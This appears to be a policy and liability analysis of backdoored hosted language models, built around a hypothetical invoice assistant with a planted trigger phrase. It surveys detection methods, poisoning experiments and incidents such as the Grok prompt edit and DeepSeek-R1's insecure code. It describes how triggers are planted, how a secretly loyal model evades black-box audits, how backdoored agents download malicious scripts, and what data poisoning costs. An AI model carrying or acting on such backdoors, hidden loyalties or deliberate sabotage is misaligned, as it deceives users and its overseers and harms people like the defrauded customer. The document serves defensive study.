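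Using BEAT may also get the builder's account suspended. At ten calls per check, screening 100,000 requests would send a million harmful prompts from that account, which an honest provider's abuse monitoring could reasonably treat as an attack. No source reports this happening to a BEAT user, but a builder should check whether its contract allows such testing and get written permission first. Using an invoice as the probe instead of a harmful prompt would avoid this problem.

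### Detectors that use output probabilities

Some APIs also return the probabilities of the most likely tokens, which is grey-box access. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses these probabilities to detect backdoors that make a model produce a fixed piece of text. Suppose an attacker puts the same target sentence in 10 percent of 10,000 training examples, and the developer trains on the data three times. The model then sees that sentence 3,000 times but each ordinary example only three times. As a result, when it produces the sentence, it gives each token a very high probability.

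ConfGuard raises an alarm when more than ten tokens in a row each have a probability above 99 percent. In ordinary text, the model usually reaches a point where several words are plausible, and the count starts again. The main tests used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and a backdoor that produced a command to download and run a malicious script. The average detection rate was 94 to 99.8 percent and the false alarm rate was 1 to 19 percent, depending on the model and the data. The check added almost no delay because it needs no extra queries.

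Harmless text can be predictable too, so *DualSentinel* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) adds a second check. It first measures entropy, or how uncertain the model is, across the 20 most likely tokens at each step. If entropy stays very low and steady for several steps, which means the top token has a probability of about 99.9 percent, DualSentinel stops the reply. It then sends the request again with an added instruction to rephrase it creatively, which should change a harmless answer but not a recited one. The method reports an attack only if entropy stays low the second time too.

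In Pang and colleagues' tests, DualSentinel caught 92 to 99 percent of attacks on average and wrongly flagged 4 to 13 percent of harmless requests, which is well above the "near-zero" rate they describe. ConfGuard caught fewer than 1 in 1,000 attacks when the target was a phrase of only a few words, because the phrase ended before ConfGuard's count reached its limit. DualSentinel can also raise an alarm when a short, highly certain reply ends early, and it caught 92 percent of these attacks.

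However, low entropy does not reveal every backdoor. *Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that monitors using entropy alone did little better than chance on two backdoors. The study tested models that handle both images and text and write out their reasoning before answering.

The invoice assistant would be a hard case for both methods. Its answer may be a single word, "approve", which is too short for ConfGuard. A model without a backdoor should also be nearly certain about most routine invoices, so DualSentinel's first check might go off constantly. Both papers consider a malicious provider, but their methods rely on probabilities that the provider reports, and a provider willing to plant a backdoor could also falsify those. These points follow from how the methods work, and neither paper tests them.

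### Protections in the builder's own application

Rewording the system prompt is the easiest defense for a builder to try, but it has worked poorly. In *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models*, Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) planted backdoors in models with 1.3 to 6 billion parameters and looked for prompts that would suppress them. Prompts that made a model more accurate at its task also tended to make the backdoor more reliable. In the largest model, the backdoor worked more than 90 percent of the time with each of 12 prompts that the attacker had not used in training. Putting the trigger into worked examples with correct answers weakened the backdoor, but a builder can only do this if they know the trigger. Kandpal and colleagues could remove the same backdoors with a short round of further training, but that requires access to the weights. These models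 are tiny by today's standards, so the study is mainly of historical interest.

Limiting what the model can do is more promising. The invoice firm could move its rule about changed bank details from the system prompt into ordinary code. The code would hold the payment if the account number on the invoice differed from the one in the supplier's record, whatever the model answered. It should also take the account number for the payment from that record, never from the model's output. The harvest phrase could still produce a wrong "approve", but the money would not go to the thief. Similarly, the private user who lost files could use an assistant that has permission to read files but not to delete them.

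When a supplier changes banks, someone at the firm should confirm it by phone, using a number already on file, not one from the invoice. If the firm handles 100,000 invoices a year and 500 of them have new bank details, this would take 500 calls. BEAT would miss the harvest phrase and raise about 5,000 false alarms on the same 100,000 invoices.

The case for permissions and phone calls rests on this reasoning, not on experiments with backdoored models. It is still strong because these controls don't depend on finding the trigger or trusting the provider. A customer who sued the firm for not running BEAT would also struggle to show that BEAT would have prevented the loss. It would be much easier to show that a phone call would have prevented it.

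The firm can also limit what it sends to the model. If its software extracts and sends only the supplier's name, the amount and the due date, a trigger phrase hidden in white text won't reach the model, though one hidden in the supplier's name still would. For invoices that need a full reading, the firm could resubmit a shortened or reworded copy and hold the payment if the decision changed. This check adapts Deletion and Paraphrase, which researchers developed for backdoors with a fixed wrong answer. It is untested on invoices, and the older methods have a mixed record. In Wang and colleagues' tests against fixed target text, ONION caught only 4 to 20 percent of attacks on average.

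A builder could also ask a second provider's model for its own decision and hold the payment if the two models disagree. The closest published evidence comes from tests of CleanGen, which compares the first model's token probabilities with those of a second model that the builder trusts. Pang and colleagues found that CleanGen wrongly flagged 75 to 100 percent of harmless requests on average, mostly because the second model was weaker and less certain. In Wang and colleagues' tests on Llama, CleanGen wrongly flagged 2 to 54 percent on average, depending on the data.

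Those results are weak evidence about how well comparing final decisions would work. Two models can word their answers differently and still both decide that an invoice should wait. The firm would have to measure how often the two models' decisions differ on its own invoices. If they differed on 2 percent, it would have 2,000 extra invoices to check in every 100,000. The second model would also have to be independent of the first. A different brand name doesn't guarantee this, because two services may run the same model, and two different models may have learned the same backdoor from the same poisoned web pages.

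## Testing a model before relying on it: results with and without the weights

Before the invoice firm relies on a hosted model, it can question the model to look for signs of a backdoor. No practical set of questions can find every backdoor a skilled attacker could build, but many attackers will use a trigger cruder than a digital signature. Researchers have planted such backdoors and measured how often different tests find them. The results depend heavily on whether the tester sees only the model's answers or can also examine its weights or training data.

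### Questioning a model that secretly favours a politician

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, studied a backdoor with no fixed trigger phrase. They fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen 2.5, an openly available model, to favour a politician they do not name. When a user voices extreme views that would help this politician if acted on, the model encourages the user to take harmful action. Otherwise it behaves like an ordinary assistant. The loyalty appeared about 70 percent of the time in new conversations that met the condition, and at most 2.5 percent of the time when the condition was missing or the user supported a different politician.

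Lamerton and Roger then audited the models with five kinds of fixed prompts. They asked each model directly whom it served, wrote the start of a confession for it to continue, and did the same in a pretend private notepad. They also had it complete raw text outside the usual chat format and write both sides of a conversation. They used ten prompts of each kind three times each, for a total of 150 trials per model at each level of auditor knowledge. The table shows the share of trials that revealed the loyalty.

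| Level | What the auditor knows | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Models can be secretly loyal to someone | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | Level 2, plus the condition that sets off the loyalty | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | Level 2, plus the politician's name | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| 5 | The condition and the name | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

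The invoice firm would be at level 1 or 2, because it doesn't know who might profit from a backdoor in its model. Zero hits in 150 trials is consistent with a true rate of about 2 percent, so the loyalty may not be completely hidden. But even an auditor who knew exactly which users triggered it found nothing without knowing the politician's name.

The rates at level 4 are low, but an auditor who asked all 150 questions would have received at least five revealing answers from each model. Recognising those answers is harder than getting them, because models under this kind of questioning also falsely claim secret loyalties. Across the whole study, a language model judge flagged 106 answers, and Lamerton and Roger rejected 35 of them by hand. They could do this because they knew what they had planted, which a real auditor would not know.

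Another test used Petri, an automated auditor that improvises conversations instead of following a list. At levels 1 to 4, Petri rated the loyal models about the same as untouched ones. At level 5, the loyal behaviour appeared in 40 to 50 percent of conversations, but the smallest untouched model gave loyal-looking answers in 70 percent. An auditor who suspects a particular politician therefore has to hold the same conversations about other politicians and compare the results. An audit covering 100 possible beneficiaries and 100 possible conditions, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 200,000 conversations.

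The models in this study are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and each Petri result comes from only 20 conversations, so the exact rates may differ for a leading hosted model.

### Letting the model talk to itself

A tester can sometimes learn more from ordinary prompts than from asking about backdoors. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* tests a method called self-feeding, which starts with an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a joke, and sends each answer back to the model as the next prompt for up to ten steps. The researchers backdoored six models with 3 to 15 billion parameters and started 20 chains on each. The backdoor appeared in 23 of the 120 chains. When they instead sent each starting prompt ten times, the backdoor appeared for only one of the 120 combinations of prompt and model.

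Recall is the share of backdoored models that a test catches, and precision is the share of flagged models that have a backdoor. Suppose a buyer checks 20 models, 10 of which have backdoors, and the test flags five models, four of them correctly. Recall is then 4 out of 10, or 40 percent, and precision is 4 out of 5, or 80 percent.

Self-feeding detected a backdoor from 23 of 120 starting prompts, a recall of 19.2 percent. The researchers also ran 120 chains on clean versions of the same models and got two false alarms, so 23 of the 25 alarms were correct, a precision of 92 percent.

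A buyer can try many starting prompts, and only one has to expose the backdoor. If each prompt does so independently with probability r, the chance that at least one of n prompts succeeds is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. With 20 prompts, a 5 percent chance per prompt gives a 64 percent chance overall, and a 20 percent chance per prompt gives 99 percent. In the experiment, at least one prompt exposed the backdoor in five of the six models. All 20 prompts failed on the sixth, and if prompts of that kind have no chance of exposing its backdoor, trying more of them won't help.

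Using many prompts also increases false alarms. Both false alarms came from the same clean model, which had mentioned surveillance in a harmless context. A buyer who rejected any model after a single alarm would have rejected one of the six clean models. Stopping each chain after four steps would have avoided both false alarms and kept all five detections, but the researchers chose that cutoff after seeing the results, so it needs a new test.

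As with BEAT, most alarms would be false if backdoors were rare. Half the chains in this experiment ran on backdoored models. If only 1 model in 100 had a backdoor, precision would drop from 92 percent to about 10 percent.

The larger problem is that backdoor examples made up 80 percent of the fine-tuning data, which the researchers think explains much of the method's success. When a model receives its own answer as a user's message, it starts to write what a user might say next, and most of the user messages in its fine-tuning data were triggers. The researchers estimate that backdoor examples would make up 1 to 3 percent of the data in a realistic attack, but they did not test self-feeding at those rates. Their backdoors were also easy to recognise, because the model printed a label such as "data exfiltration". The invoice assistant's backdoor would be harder to recognise, because the harvest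 phrase makes it print "approve", which is also one of its routine outputs.

### Reading the training data

Checking the training data worked much better for Lamerton and Roger than questioning the models. They fine-tuned three more models on mixtures in which 12.5, 6.25 and 3.125 percent of the conversations were poisoned. The fixed questions found nothing at levels 1 to 3, and only 2 of 450 trials succeeded at level 4. They then had another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read 100 random conversations from each mixture and rate how concerning each one was as training data, without telling it about the politician or any loyalty.

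Of the conversations with the highest rating, 5 of 7 were poisoned in the first mixture, 3 of 5 in the second and 1 of 3 in the third, a precision of 71, 60 and 33 percent. Lamerton and Roger do not report recall, but samples of 100 would contain about 12, 6 and 3 poisoned conversations, so the check probably caught between a third and a half of them. A developer can read far more than 100 conversations, and finding one poisoned conversation is enough to start an investigation.

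This is the fairest evidence for the value of data access, because the questions and the data check concerned the same backdoors. But it somewhat overstates how well the data check works, because the poisoned conversations encouraged people to do extreme things, which a reader looking for concerning material would notice. A set of invoices that pairs "settled under harvest terms" with approvals would look like ordinary bookkeeping. To find that pattern, the developer might have to search for unusual phrases that always come with the same answer, a method this study did not test. Lamerton and Roger also warn that more sophisticated attackers may be able to write poisoned data that passes inspection.

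### Scanning the weights

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that they built at Microsoft. It works from the model's files and requires no knowledge of the trigger or of what the trigger does. Microsoft lists three signatures of a backdoored model on which the scanner relies:

- The trigger distorts the model's attention, the mechanism that sets how strongly each part of a text influences the processing of the rest. The words of the trigger influence one another strongly but have unusually weak links to the rest of the prompt. The model's output also becomes much less random.
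- The model tends to memorise the examples that taught it the backdoor, and it often reproduces them when a tester gives it an almost empty prompt.
- The trigger is fuzzy, so part of it or a slightly garbled version often works too. A tester can therefore expose the backdoor without recovering the exact phrase.

The scanner first gives the model only the opening that normally comes before a user's message and collects 510 continuations under different settings. It then picks out strings that recur, since the trigger may be among them. Next, it puts pieces of these strings in front of ordinary prompts and measures the effect on the model's attention, certainty and answers. Finally, it tries the ten most suspicious candidates and reports a backdoor if any changes the output by more than a set amount.

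Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 13 clean models and 47 backdoored ones, 45 of which they had made themselves. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In 41 of the backdoored models, the trigger made the model repeat a fixed hostile sentence, and the scanner caught 36 of these, or 88 percent. In the five it missed, the trigger either was not among the recurring strings or did not make the final ten. In the other six backdoored models, the trigger made the model write insecure code, and the scanner caught five.

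The scanner raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models in the fixed-sentence test. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a scanner with a false positive rate of about 20 percent could plausibly get the same result. A company scanning thousands of models would need a much larger test before it could trust an alarm.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two rival methods on some of the same models, which allows a rough comparison between levels of access. ICLScan needs only text answers but found these backdoors only when the tester already knew the hostile sentence. BAIT needs output probabilities, which it uses to try to reconstruct the sentence.

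| Models with a fixed-sentence backdoor | ICLScan (text) | BAIT (probabilities) | The scanner (weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 Gemma models, 270 million parameters | 67% | not finished in 24 hours | 83% |
| 6 Qwen models, 1.5 billion | 0% | 43% | 67% |
| 12 Phi models, about 4 billion | 33% | 92% | 100% |
| 12 Llama models, 8 billion | 42% | 77% | 83% |

Detection was better with more access in every row, though the gap between having probabilities and having weights was often small. The comparison is limited because the scanner's developers ran it on models they had made. The rates for BAIT also do not correspond to whole numbers of models, so they are best read as approximate. Still, the results suggest that a provider could help its customers considerably just by returning output probabilities.

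Microsoft says the scanner does not work on proprietary models that outsiders can reach only through an API. The invoice firm could use the scanner only if someone had published the model's weights. Even then, the result would apply to the published weights, and the firm would still have to trust that the provider's server runs the same ones.

The scanner might miss the harvest phrase, even though a fixed phrase that leads to a fixed answer looks like a good target for it. In the fixed-sentence test, the scanner's last step checks candidates on questions such as what the capital of France is, and a backdoor that affects only payment decisions might not change those answers. Whoever ran the scan would need invoices as test prompts, preferably ones the assistant should hold. The provider has the weights but may not know what its customers use the model for, so it would need the firm's help.

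### A larger test on 800 models

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) made about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They assume the tester has the weights and knows which bad behaviour to look for, such as answering harmful requests or attacking a named person. The tester has no clean version of the model and no training data, which the attacker may have deleted.

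The researchers' most successful search hardly used the weights. It added each of about 24,000 words and word fragments to about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often the bad behaviour followed. The true trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. Three methods that used the weights to calculate a trigger never recovered the true one. They instead found jailbreaks, which are strings that get past a model's safety training whether or not it has a backdoor.

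Hughes and colleagues gave the ranking method an important advantage by putting the true trigger on the list of candidates. Their result shows that a trigger often stands out once someone tries it, but not that a tester would think to try it. A customer could run the same search through an API, but it would take 3.6 million queries for each behaviour and would still miss the harvest phrase, because the list consists mostly of single words and fragments.

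The weights were more useful for sorting the candidate triggers afterwards. On some models, many random words produced the bad behaviour, and in one case the true trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues measured how strongly the tested behaviour depended on the input and the weights together. Most planted triggers reduced this measure by at least a fifth, while most accidental ones did not. Filtering the candidates by this measure removed most of the false ones and kept nearly all the planted triggers.

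Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method they tested reliably finds every backdoor. One of their backdoors made a model speak negatively about a famous person whenever that person came up. It had no special trigger word, so a tester would have to suspect the right person first, much as the auditors needed the politician's name.

### The case against relying on weight access

A provider could reasonably object that a duty to scan would achieve little, since scans miss backdoors too. The 0 percent in the politician study and the 88 percent in the scanner study don't show whether this is true, because the studies tested different backdoors. A loyalty that depends on a user's political views is much harder to find than a fixed phrase, and nobody in these studies ran the scanner on the loyal models.

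Direct evidence supports the provider's objection. Qin, Hua and colleagues used models' internal activity to work out which situation triggers a known bad action. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the scanner's memory-extraction method on a backdoor of their own and found only weak signs that the model had memorised its poisoned examples. The scanner relies heavily on such memorised examples. A scan of the weights would also miss a backdoor in the server's code.

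Weight access also makes methods other than the scanner possible. Haselhorst and colleagues take a public model they assume is clean and train it to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the imitation learns the normal behaviour but not the hidden one. The tester then gives both models a large set of other prompts and looks at the ones where the models' internal activity differs most. These prompts are often about a similar subject to the trigger, even if none of them contains it.

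On eight backdoored models, this method scored between 0.40 and 0.91 for ranking relevant prompts near the top of the list, where 1 is perfect. Random orderings scored between 0.17 and 0.31. The researchers had deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, so a tester with a less suitable set might do worse. When they tried training a model to evade the method, the backdoor became weaker.

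A tester who can retrain a model can get it to describe its own backdoor. *From Poisoned to Aware* describes a form of further training that enables a poisoned model to state its trigger precisely. When asked directly, the loyal models did not describe their backdoors until the auditor knew the politician's name.

Given this objection, a clean scan shouldn't be treated as a guarantee, but scanning is still worthwhile. The scanner caught most of the simple backdoors in its tests, and a simple backdoor could have cost the invoice firm's customer $400,000. Other methods that use the weights can find some backdoors that the scanner misses. A provider that ran several of these methods would still miss some backdoors, but it would have a much better chance of finding one than a customer who could only ask the model questions.

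### Who can run which check

| Check | What it needs | Who can run it on a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions, Petri | text answers | any customer |
| Self-feeding | text answers and a way to recognise bad ones | any customer |
| BAIT | output probabilities | a customer whose API returns them |
| Attention and memory scanner | weights | the provider, or an auditor it admits |
| Comparison with an imitation model | weights | the provider, or an auditor it admits |
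| Training a model to state its trigger | weights and permission to retrain a copy | the provider, or an auditor it admits |
| Reading the training data | the data | the developer, or an auditor it admits |

It makes sense to place the duty to run a check on the party that can run it. The provider can scan the weights, and one scan covers every customer who uses that version of the model. Otherwise, each builder would have to pay for its own test queries and would probably learn less. The company that trained the model can check the training data. A provider that hosts another company's model can scan the weights itself, but it would have to ask the developer for evidence about the data.

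A provider's own checks are most useful against poisoned data, because an honest provider wants to find the backdoor as much as its customers do. They offer little protection if the provider planted the backdoor itself, and an insider might be able to tamper with the scan or its results. In those cases, customers need an outside auditor with access to the weights. The auditor could work on the provider's computers, so the provider would not have to hand over a copy of the weights. The auditor would also need proof that the servers customers use run the weights it examined.

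The provider should have a duty to run reasonable checks and report what those checks covered, including the model version and the false positive rates measured on clean models. After a loss, a court could ask whether a scanner available at the time would have caught the backdoor, and whether the provider had used it. The invoice firm could not have run the scanner without the weights, so it makes little sense to ask the same question of the firm. But the firm can send the provider or its auditor a set of invoices that the assistant must always hold, so that the people with the weights can recognize a wrong answer.

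## Compromised models whose provider did not intend it

A provider can also sell a compromised model without meaning to. A planted trigger comes from someone who had access to the model or the service around it, while a poisoned trigger comes from someone who had access only to the training data. An unexplained trigger makes a model behave worse, but nobody is known to have intended this, and it may be that nobody put the trigger there.

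### The 250-document experiment

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that a poisoner did not need to control a fixed share of the training data to plant the backdoor they tested. Researchers had assumed that a fixed share was necessary. Larger models train on more text, so the poisoner would soon need millions of documents, and the largest models would be the safest.

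The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models, covering all four sizes, received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest saw over 20 times as much text as the smallest. The other half, all of the two smaller sizes, received either half or double that ratio. In each model's training data, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random among the clean ones. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens. These documents were meant to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

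To measure this, Souly and colleagues gave each model 300 test passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its continuations, a measure of how unpredictable the text is. A rise of 50 already indicated visibly damaged text. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at the end of training in models of every size. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 percent of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 percent for the largest.

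The planted behaviour, producing gibberish, was nearly harmless. Anthropic, which took part in the study, explains that gibberish is easy to measure in a model that has only learned to continue text, while behaviours such as writing insecure code can be measured reliably only after further training. If the invoice assistant had this backdoor, it would answer the thief's invoice with gibberish, and no payment would go out.

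Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their backdoor would survive safety training. They found that extra training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor, one that made a model switch from English to German. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the study does not by itself prove that 250 documents could make a frontier model steal data.

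Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, using a trigger that switched off refusals. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to an attack on a small Llama model. They also poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, where the customer supplies the examples and OpenAI runs the training. If the invoice firm had fine-tuned its assistant on old invoices and a thief had slipped poisoned ones among them, the firm itself would have introduced the backdoor.

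Adding clean data is therefore an unreliable defence, though it can help when there are few poisoned examples. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes a backdoor that made a model with 8 billion parameters answer "Michael" in German. Among 100,000 clean examples, 500 poisoned ones were enough to create the backdoor, but 400 were not. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the backdoor's peak success rate stayed between 42 and 62 percent however many clean examples the researchers added, up to 400,000.

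### Later results on harmful behaviour and safety training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a much more dangerous behaviour in fully trained models. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1 percent of it poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. Because of the poisoned text, the models learned to download and run a script from the attacker's website when they encountered a trigger. One trigger was a row of rare punctuation marks, and the other was any file path containing "anthropic", which could occur on a target's computer without the attacker putting it there.

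The backdoor survived, and the largest model produced the malicious command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7 percent of test prompts with the file-path trigger. The figure was 13.1 percent for the smallest model with the same trigger, and 10.5 percent for the largest model with the punctuation trigger. Without a trigger, the command appeared in at most 0.06 percent of answers. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on standard tests, so a developer that ran only those tests would not have detected the backdoor.

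The file-path trigger succeeded on 92.7 percent of prompts when the poisoned documents simply stated the rule linking it to the command, for instance in a note about a routine software fix. It succeeded on only 3.2 percent when the documents showed conversations in which an assistant ran the command. Hu and colleagues did not test anything like invoice fraud, but by analogy, a web page stating that "harvest terms" means a supplier's new bank details are already verified might do more damage than many fake invoices.

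However, this attack needed far more than 250 documents. A rate of 0.1 percent meant about 500,000 documents. With 2,500, the punctuation trigger worked on 1.4 percent of prompts, and that figure comes from a single training run.

An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance of doing this by posting comments on other people's websites. They found comment sections on 3.4 percent of a sample of crawled pages. They inserted poisoned comments into saved copies of such pages and ran the copies through the tools that developers use to extract and filter text. About 72 percent of the comments survived extraction, and 5.5 percent of those survived filtering. Multiplying the three rates gives a 0.13 percent chance that an attempt to post a poisoned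 comment on a random page would get it into the training data.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, which automated commenting could manage. Placing 2,500 would take about 1.9 million pages, and placing 500,000 would take almost 400 million. The attack that produces gibberish therefore takes the least effort, while the attack that worked reliably on an agent looks very difficult by this method. An attacker with a more effective method than posting comments would need to try fewer pages.

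The two studies found opposite effects of model size. Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more of the backdoor after clean training. Graf and colleagues poisoned models to prefer one company over its rival, and found that larger models kept less of the preference. Models with 65 million parameters kept about 40 percent of the effect, while those with 709 million kept under 15 percent. The difference may arise because a command tied to a trigger lasts better than a mild general preference. But all these models are far smaller than the leading hosted ones, so neither trend reliably predicts how those would behave.

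When an outsider poisons a developer's data, the developer does not know about the backdoor and could only partly have prevented it. Hu and colleagues note that a filter would have to catch nearly every poisoned document, since a few that get through may be enough, and that poisoned documents written in ordinary prose are hard to detect. Anthropic is more optimistic, because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned text first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the finished model. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before they run. Either the provider or the invoice firm could do this.

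### The unauthorised edit to Grok's instructions

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into answers on unrelated subjects. The answers were public replies on X, the social network that Musk also owns, and users noticed within hours. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) cites a reply to a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics.

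The next day, xAI said in a statement quoted by Gizmodo that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone had made "an unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), xAI admitted that its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented" and promised further checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. It also published Grok's system prompts on GitHub. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI did not say what had happened to the staff involved.

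The edit changed the instructions that accompany each request and left the weights unchanged, so a scan of the weights would have found nothing. This also made the edit quick to undo, and Grok seemed to behave normally again the next day. The only service xAI named was the bot on X. If the edit went no further, it would not have affected developers who used xAI's models through its API with their own system prompts.

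Users could not have identified the cause from Grok's answers, because an edited prompt, a retrained model and a tampering router can all produce the same strange reply. Some of Grok's replies described an instruction to treat the genocide claim as real, but a model's description of its own instructions can be made up. xAI's explanation was also incomplete. Grok had questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust's death toll as well, and The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not clarified whether the same prompt edit was the cause.

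This edit was not a backdoor, because it had no trigger. Without one, it spoiled even answers about baseball, so people caught it quickly. An insider at the invoice firm's provider could just as easily add a line telling the model to approve any invoice containing "settled under harvest terms". Every answer would then look normal until the thief submitted an invoice with that phrase.

The only evidence that xAI's management did not know about the change is xAI's own statement. The company could have prevented the change more easily than a developer can keep poisoned text out of data collected from the web. A system that blocks any prompt change until a second person approves it is a standard precaution in software. xAI also had a warning, because it had already blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February, according to The Decoder. Publishing the prompts is useful, but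 readers cannot check that the servers use the published text.

### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its model R1 in January 2025. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that the model wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned topics that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive. CrowdStrike sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in alarming findings about AI-written code.

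CrowdStrike gave R1 50 programming tasks under a system prompt that described it as an assistant that generates code. In 120 variants of the prompt, CrowdStrike added whom the code was for, such as "a financial institution" or a group "run by Uyghurs", although this had no bearing on the tasks. R1 attempted each task five times under every version of the prompt, producing 250 answers per version. Another language model scored the code for security flaws. Its judgment of whether code was vulnerable matched a human reviewer's in 91 percent of a sample of 85 answers.

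With no added context in the prompt, 19 percent of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. The figure rose to 27.2 percent when CrowdStrike added that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 percent, though more exactly it is 43 percent, or about 8 more flawed programs in every 100.

CrowdStrike ran the weights directly, without DeepSeek's API or app, so filters there could not affect the results. The behaviour must therefore come from the model itself, and any other company that hosts the same weights could pass it on without knowing about it. A smaller model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers showed the same pattern, often more strongly. But the study did not measure the hosted service, where a different version or an added instruction could change the rates.

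R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, in 45 percent of cases. Sometimes it wrote a detailed plan in its reasoning and then declined in its final answer.

CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to settle the cause, but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests the insecure code is a side effect of training R1 to follow "core socialist values", as Chinese law requires of AI services. That training may have taught R1 to associate certain names with bad things, so that it also wrote worse code when those names came up. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, which summarises an earlier Washington Post report on CrowdStrike's tests, lists other possibilities, including deliberate sabotage and a shortage of good training material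 about some regions. DeepSeek had not responded to the Post.

Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects that CrowdStrike picked its most striking results, because CrowdStrike gives the 27 percent figure for one very specific scenario and no comparable rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in general. A rough calculation supports his concern. If the added words had no effect, a gap as large as the Tibet one would appear between two sets of 250 answers about 3 percent of the time, so chance alone would produce three or four such gaps among 120 variants.

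The word "Tibet" may also explain less of the increase than the comparison suggests. According to Tom's Hardware, the flaw rate in the earlier figures was 22.8 percent for industrial control systems with no political group mentioned. If that figure comes from comparable tests, nearly half of the rise from 19 to 27.2 percent is due to the industrial setting. But in the same earlier figures, the rate was 42.1 percent when the control system was for the Islamic State, a much larger effect that is unlikely to be due to chance if the samples were of similar size.

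An attempt to replicate CrowdStrike's result failed. In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz and a colleague compared two of CrowdStrike's triggers with a neutral prompt on 20 tasks, five times each, and saw no noticeable difference. With only 100 answers per wording, the test would miss a real rise from 19 to 27 percent about seven times in ten. In one experiment, their grader also marked about 85 percent of the neutral answers as vulnerable, which left little room for an increase. A further test on 282 samples, graded by code-analysis software instead of a language model, had a better chance of detecting the effect but did not find it either. In the post, gersonkroiz warns that CrowdStrike had left out many details of its method and acknowledges lacking a background in security.

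*What's in America's Code?* (2026), a later study by Booz Allen Hamilton, found a related pattern with a different trigger. It compared four Chinese models with one American model, and three of the Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when the user appeared to work for the US government. Booz Allen is a US defence contractor and has an interest in the result. An AI-written entry in the OECD's incident database, *Chinese AI Models Generate Vulnerable Code for US Users, Raising Security Concerns* (2026), mentions that some experts question the study's method.

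The evidence for an effect in R1 is suggestive, but the evidence that anyone intended it is very weak. "Backdoor" is a doubtful name for it, because R1 also writes insecure code when the sensitive words are absent, though less often. DeepSeek may not have known about the effect, but it could have run the same test before release, and CrowdStrike says that political biases were fairly easy to anticipate.

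A builder can run this test through an API because the builder knows which words describe its own customers and does not have to guess a secret phrase. It would need about 400 answers to prompts with those words and 400 to prompts without them to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 19 to 27 percent.

### What intent changes for the person harmed

The customer's $400,000 loss is the same whether an employee planted the harvest phrase, an outsider poisoned the data, or the model picked up the association by accident. But the cause affects what should happen next. A dishonest employee may try again by another route, so someone has to find and remove them. Poisoned documents will stay in the developer's collection and may affect the next model trained on it. If the trigger is unexplained, there is nobody to catch, so the only remedy is to test and retrain.

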